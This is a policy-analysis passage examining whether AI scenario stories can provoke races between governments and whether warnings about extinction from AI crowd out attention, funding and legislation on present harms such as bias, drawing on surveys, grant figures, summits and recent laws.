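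Earlier research on whether scenario exercises improve decisions is mixed. In several European countries, foresight exercises about technology influenced which research governments funded but had little effect on regulation. OECD countries that made more use of foresight also tended to have more effective innovation policies, which could mean foresight helps or that well-run governments are good at both. Few of the exercises produced findings tied to a particular law, budget or agency.

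Azin and Zandhessami mention three reasons for this gap: the exercises look further ahead than politicians do, a separate team usually carries them out, and officials have no accepted way to turn a story about the future into a policy. The British scenarios reduce the first problem by stopping at 2030, roughly one parliament ahead, which makes them easier for a minister to act on.

Some organisations aren't ready to learn from an exercise, however good it is. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful case with a failed one and argues that interviews before the workshop can help reveal whether an organisation is receptive. It describes a kind of inertia in which managers prop up a failing strategy, put off a hard choice or pass it to someone else. The players in Healey and Hodgkinson's simulation could change strategy on their own, but an official who leaves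 a workshop convinced that the department's AI policy is wrong may have to persuade a minister, a finance ministry and a parliament.

### Stories that encourage races

A scenario can also influence decisions in ways its writers did not want. If a scenario convinces enough people that an AI race between the United States and China is unavoidable, each government may speed up because it expects the other to.

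Moore's Law began as an observation about chips and became a target for the industry, so the forecast helped bring about what it predicted. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace. The shared target was useful because suppliers, investors and governments could plan for the same date. Sarma and colleagues think a shared AI timeline could similarly help people coordinate safety research and regulation. They also warn that pessimistic forecasts may make people complacent and optimistic ones may speed up development.

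A simple example shows how a story could start a race that neither side wants. Two governments each decide whether to hold back or race. The table shows what each choice is worth to a government, depending on what its rival does.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the probability a government gives to its rival racing. The expected values are

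hold back: 4 − 4*q*

race: 3 − *q*

Holding back is better as long as *q* is below one third. If both governments initially estimate *q* at 20 percent, both hold back and each gets 4. If a widely read story raises both estimates to 40 percent, both race and each gets 2. The story will look like a correct prediction, although it helped cause the race.

But a story may also persuade its readers that a race would be a disaster. If both governments believe that a race would be worth −10 to each instead of 2, holding back is better whatever the value of *q*. *AI 2027* could have either effect, since it has a Chinese company only two months behind and an ending in which the race kills everyone. Readers who mainly remember how small the gap is will probably want to go faster.

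A successful warning can also look wrong in hindsight. If governments slow down because of a story about a race, the race won't happen, and critics may later call the story alarmist. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts can provoke regulation that changes events, which is another reason to be careful when grading a scenario against what happened.

Moore's Law shows that a forecast can coordinate companies that already want to make better chips. It is weaker evidence about rival governments, which have reasons to race even if nobody writes stories about it. In the transport workshops, experts who had seen only one scenario tended to move towards the investments that suited it, which suggests a more direct reason for concern. Intelligence Rising goes further by putting its players in a race from the start. Its designers hope that people who have seen how badly races end will work harder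 to avoid one, but players may also learn to expect cheating from the other side. The organisers could test this by asking players, before and after the game, how likely the United States and China would be to keep a treaty on AI.

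## Whether talk of distant AI risks crowds out present harms

Warnings about distant AI dangers could also do harm by drawing attention and money away from the harms AI already causes. Critics such as Hanna and Bender argue that warnings about extinction do this. Researchers have run experiments on the effect on public opinion. For funding, summits and laws, they have only cases in which several things changed at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the warnings.

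### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, on either existential risks from AI, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

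Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. In Study 1, participants rated how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up probability and seriousness, so in the later studies they also asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

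The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings. The P values are adjusted for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
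| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously. Six of the seven estimates for present harms were also positive, though only the Study 1 estimate is statistically significant after adjustment. If reading about extinction made people less concerned about present harms such as biased software, most of these estimates should have been negative.

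The exception is the rated impact of present harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5 percent threshold three or four would look significant by chance even if none were true. That is a good reason to adjust the P values, but a result of 0.051 only just misses the threshold and is worth retesting. Study 3 retested it and found no fall. Its estimate and P value imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely among Americans. But half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and Study 3 had none. The fall may have occurred mainly in Britain, where nobody has yet tried to replicate it.

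In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if taken literally, since extinction would kill everyone. Participants probably gave a high rating to anything very bad, so their ratings are weak evidence of how they would divide a budget.

### Why opinions can't settle the question

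People can give the highest rating to any number of dangers, but they have limited money and time to address them. Suppose a legislator rates both discrimination and extinction 9 out of 10, and her committee has 12 days for hearings on AI. The committee had planned to spend nine days on discrimination, but after a wave of warnings about extinction, it spends five days on extinction and only four on discrimination. She is still as worried about discrimination as before, so a survey of her concerns would not detect the distraction.

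The experiments also lasted only minutes, while the public has read about AI and extinction for years. The control group read nothing, but in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare readers of the two kinds of story over a long period.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants whether they would support or sign a petition for responsible AI, and in Study 2 whether they supported various AI policies. These answers are closer to political action than the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, but the article's main text reports only the ratings.

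The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", said after the experiments came out that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the argument was wrong about policy as well as public opinion, because campaigners on both sides had benefited from each other's efforts since 2023 even though they were unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he is a critic of extinction warnings, but it is one observer's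 reading of politics.

### Which messages move people

Talk of extinction is unlikely to crowd out other concerns if the public takes little interest in it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), using 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last.

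Campaigners ran this test. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the five scenarios with two endings each. They say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so their result goes against what they might have hoped, which makes it somewhat more believable. They also had practical reasons to want an accurate answer.

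Participants had to choose between messages, however, so a low score for extinction doesn't mean they were unconcerned about it. Each theme also had only three messages, so one could shift the average considerably. Without an odd message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme would have averaged zero, neither liked nor disliked, instead of scoring well below that. Better wording might likewise raise the score for extinction. According to the abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The team also didn't check whether anyone went on to sign a petition or call a representative.

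According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the pause letter and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The team concludes that people who fear extinction should campaign on jobs and children, because this would create demand for rules that reduce AI risk in general. If they follow this advice, fear of extinction will lead to more public discussion of present harms. Workers might still object if campaigners used their worries to win rules on superintelligence and then did nothing about jobs.

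### Attention and policy after the 2023 warnings

By late 2023 there was some evidence about how the year's warnings had affected attention, funding and policy. Google searches for most of the leading AI ethics researchers and organisations had held steady or risen since the spring. A simple statistical model of these searches linked greater interest in existential risk with less interest in copyright, but with more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. For most topics it found no clear effect. Models like this can't separate the effect of extinction warnings from the effect of other AI news, so the results are only suggestive.

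In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* that the number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191, a 440 percent increase, and enacted 14. Many of the new state laws dealt with present concerns such as profiling, police use of AI and deepfakes in political advertising. ChatGPT's release probably explains most of the increase, but the increase still shows that legislators' attention to AI can grow.

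Hatz and colleagues also surveyed local elected officials across the United States, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The second survey began about six weeks after the pause letter. General support for regulating AI had risen, while the officials' expectations of harm and their support for checking hiring software for bias had not changed significantly. This is reassuring because the respondents hold office, but the test is weak. Each official saw five of the 15 questions about specific policies, so only about 170 in each survey answered the one on hiring software, too few to detect a modest fall. The respondents also differed between the surveys, and ChatGPT came out in between.

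President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing both its protections against discrimination and its reporting duties for the most powerful models. This is hard to explain as concern about distant risks crowding out concern about present harms, or the reverse.

### Money since 2023

The Ford Foundation, a major supporter of AI ethics groups, gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Both 2023 grants came after that spring's warnings about extinction from AI.

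Funding for distant risks has grown much faster since then. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

The largest comparable effort on present concerns is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations launched in October 2025, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). They pledged $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* says much of this will come through the members' own grant programmes, so some of it may be money they would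 have spent anyway.

On these figures, Coefficient Giving alone will spend about ten times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI spends in an average year. The gap between individual grants is wider. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes a first round of $8 million for 12 organisations, in which DAIR and the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, received $500,000 each. (The other $10 million was for an open call for community-led projects, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September.) Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution, is 20 times the whole first round.

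So present harms receive a small share of this money, but the amount available for them appears to have grown. There is little sign that Coefficient Giving took its new money from present harms or that other funders followed its example. Coefficient Giving says it is also expanding its work on global health and farm animal welfare, and Ford and MacArthur made their joint pledge while spending on distant risks was doubling. A full answer would need figures from smaller donors, universities and governments.

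Some funding may be shifting towards security. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and AI, four times what the institute got in the first Humanity AI round. This shift need not take money away from work on present harms, since armies and border agencies already use AI. But the grant suggests that an organisation known for criticising the industry can now raise more money by working on security.

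The effect on researchers is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for the best staff. Higher salaries could draw computer scientists away from work on present harms, such as auditing hiring software. But much of the recruiting is aimed at other people. Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in staff of the leading AI companies, and it gave $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Nobody seems to have counted how many researchers have moved from present harms to distant risks.

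### Three summits and an institute

The British government put distant risks first at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers, and the other covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations complained in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI", according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions that signed the letter, quotes a further complaint that the event was closed and focused too much on speculation about remote risks. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists academics and members of the House of Lords among the supporters.

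A summit has limited seats and hours, so in this sense talk of extinction did crowd out talk of present harms. The organisers had chosen to leave bias and job losses mainly to national governments and existing international bodies, but said this wasn't meant to minimise those harms. The summit also drew attention to what it left out. AI Fringe (2023), a series of public events in the same week, included groups that the official programme had excluded.

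It is less clear that British policy suffered. In a white paper in March 2023, before Sunak announced the Bletchley summit, the government had already decided against new AI legislation. The government's wish to avoid burdening companies explains the lack of new protections for workers better than the summit does.

Later summits provide a rough test. If talk of distant risks had been crowding out present harms, governments should have done more about those harms once they spent less time on distant risks. The Paris summit of February 2025 dealt much more with investment, jobs and the public interest, and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing declaration. In the same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. India's summit in February 2026 took people, planet and progress as its themes.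 Neither summit produced binding protections against discrimination or wrongful arrest. Governments spent much of the time on economic growth, which suits industry and was also a goal of the hosts.

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias, a present harm, therefore lost attention at a public body, but fraud and child sexual abuse, which are also present harms, gained it. Security policy explains this choice much better than fear of extinction does, since the government kept the subjects that police and security agencies care about and dropped one that had become politically awkward, especially in Washington.

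### Laws of 2025 and 2026

If legislators' interest in distant risks blocks action on present harms, we would expect laws on frontier models (the most capable AI systems) to advance while laws on present harms stall. The recent record is mixed.

| Law | Main concern | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, United States | Intimate images | Became law in May 2025 |
| SB 53, California | Frontier models | Became law in September 2025 |
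| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier models | Applies from January 2027 |
| HB 3773, Illinois | Discrimination at work | Took effect in January 2026 |
| SB 7, California | Automated management | Governor vetoed it in October 2025 |
| HB 2094, Virginia | Discrimination | Governor vetoed it in March 2025 |
| SB 24-205, Colorado | Discrimination | Legislators postponed it in August 2025 |
| High-risk duties, European Union | Hiring, credit, policing and other uses | Legislators postponed them in 2026 |

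Within about two weeks, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, and vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying only on software to dismiss or discipline workers. This seems to support the critics, but SB 53 mainly affects a few very large AI developers, while SB 7 would have affected employers across the state. Business groups opposed SB 7, and Newsom objected that its rules were too broad. Industry pressure is a fairly good explanation for all three vetoes and postponements of American discrimination and employment laws in the table. It can stop laws on distant risks too, as in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill on frontier models, after heavy lobbying by technology companies.

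The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It passed easily, though the same Congress enacted no general AI law to address either discrimination or extinction risk. Few companies want to defend such images, but many employers use hiring software that a discrimination law could restrict. A law's success seems to depend more on how much it burdens people or businesses, and which ones, than on whether the harm is present or distant.

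The European Union's delay of some AI rules is harder to dismiss as evidence of crowding out. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models, which cover large-scale dangers, had begun on time in August 2025. Someone who believes in crowding out would expect the duties on large-scale dangers to come first.

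Other explanations are better, however. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and different experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose models, so the two projects competed little for the same people. European companies had asked for a two-year pause in both sets of duties, and they mostly succeeded on the rules that would affect ordinary businesses. The same amending law banned AI systems for making intimate images without consent, so legislators addressed one present harm while they postponed protection against others.

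Party politics is another explanation in the United States. Hatz and colleagues found that Republican officials were significantly less supportive of bias audits for hiring than Democrats were, although the two parties had fairly similar expectations of AI's effects. Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, uses a survey of 129 state legislators and cases from Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to examine how AI policy became partisan. A discrimination bill may therefore fail because of which party holds the governor's office, regardless of the debate about superintelligence.

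Legislators can also give present harms plenty of attention and still address them inadequately. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by state legislative committees and found that they often discussed algorithmic bias but reduced it to a matter of requiring risk assessments. The committees treated AI as unavoidable and harm as something that happens to individuals. Critics who want governments to ask whether a system should exist at all would have objected to this even if nobody had mentioned human extinction.

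### The five channels

The evidence differs a good deal between the five ways in which critics say crowding out happens.

| Channel | Evidence so far | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Three experiments, one message test, search data | Brief exposure probably has little or no effect |
| Money | Growing grants for both, from mostly different donors | Smaller share, but no sign of a smaller amount |
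| Researchers' time | Rising salaries and demand in AI safety | Plausible for some computer scientists, unmeasured |
| Legislative agendas | More bills on present harms since 2023, some later delays | Real at the Bletchley summit, unproven for laws |
| Political cover | Voluntary promises, industry lobbying | Plausible in particular cases, hard to test |

Political cover is the hardest to assess because companies don't announce their motives. The voluntary commitments of 2023, which Hanna and Bender criticise, covered research on bias and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities, so companies could use promises about either to look responsible. When companies oppose a law, they more often warn about lost innovation or competition from China than about extinction. And if they talked about extinction only as a distraction, they would have had less reason to fight SB 1047 so hard.

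Talk of distant AI risks could still take legislators' time away from present harms, since a list of laws does not show the many small choices committee chairs make about hearings and amendments.

### How to test the rest

An existing experiment could be adapted to test whether talk of distant AI risks crowds out present harms. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each email was randomly chosen to tell a story, give expert information, or, as a control, only describe the think tank. The story and expert emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. Compared with the control, stories raised engagement by 34 percent and expert information raised it by 28 percent. Legislators responded as much to ethics as to technological competition.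 In *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) say one of the stories was about Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error.

None of the emails was about extinction, and the researchers measured only clicks and attendance at an online seminar. A new study could offer legislators' offices one of four briefings at random: on extinction, on present harms, on both, or on how AI works. It would follow each legislator for a full session and count bills, amendments and questions at hearings. If distant risks crowd out present ones, legislators briefed on extinction should do less about discrimination than those briefed only on how AI works, and those briefed on both should do less than those briefed only on present harms.

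Inviting legislators to a briefing by email would probably have too small an effect to detect. Suppose 10 percent of legislators normally sponsor a bill on a present harm. With about 1,825 offices in each group, the study could reliably detect a fall to about 7 percent. But if only one office in ten attended, the figure would fall only to 9 percent, even if the briefing stopped every attendee from sponsoring such a bill. The organisers would therefore have to visit offices in person. This is feasible, because in earlier field experiments in two state legislatures, lobbyists briefed randomly chosen legislators on bills and researchers checked who then co-sponsored them. Briefed legislators could also influence colleagues in the comparison group. Assigning whole committees to the same briefing would reduce that problem but require a larger sample.

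There are too few large funders to use the same approach. Researchers could instead compare, over time, foundations that begin to support work on distant risks with similar foundations that don't. If the first group's grants for work on present harms then grew more slowly than the second group's, that would be evidence of crowding out, especially if staff confirmed that the two kinds of application had competed for the same budget.

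To test whether companies use talk of extinction as political cover, investigators would need the companies' lobbying records and notes of their meetings with officials. They could then see whether a company brought up extinction while arguing against a rule on products it already sold.
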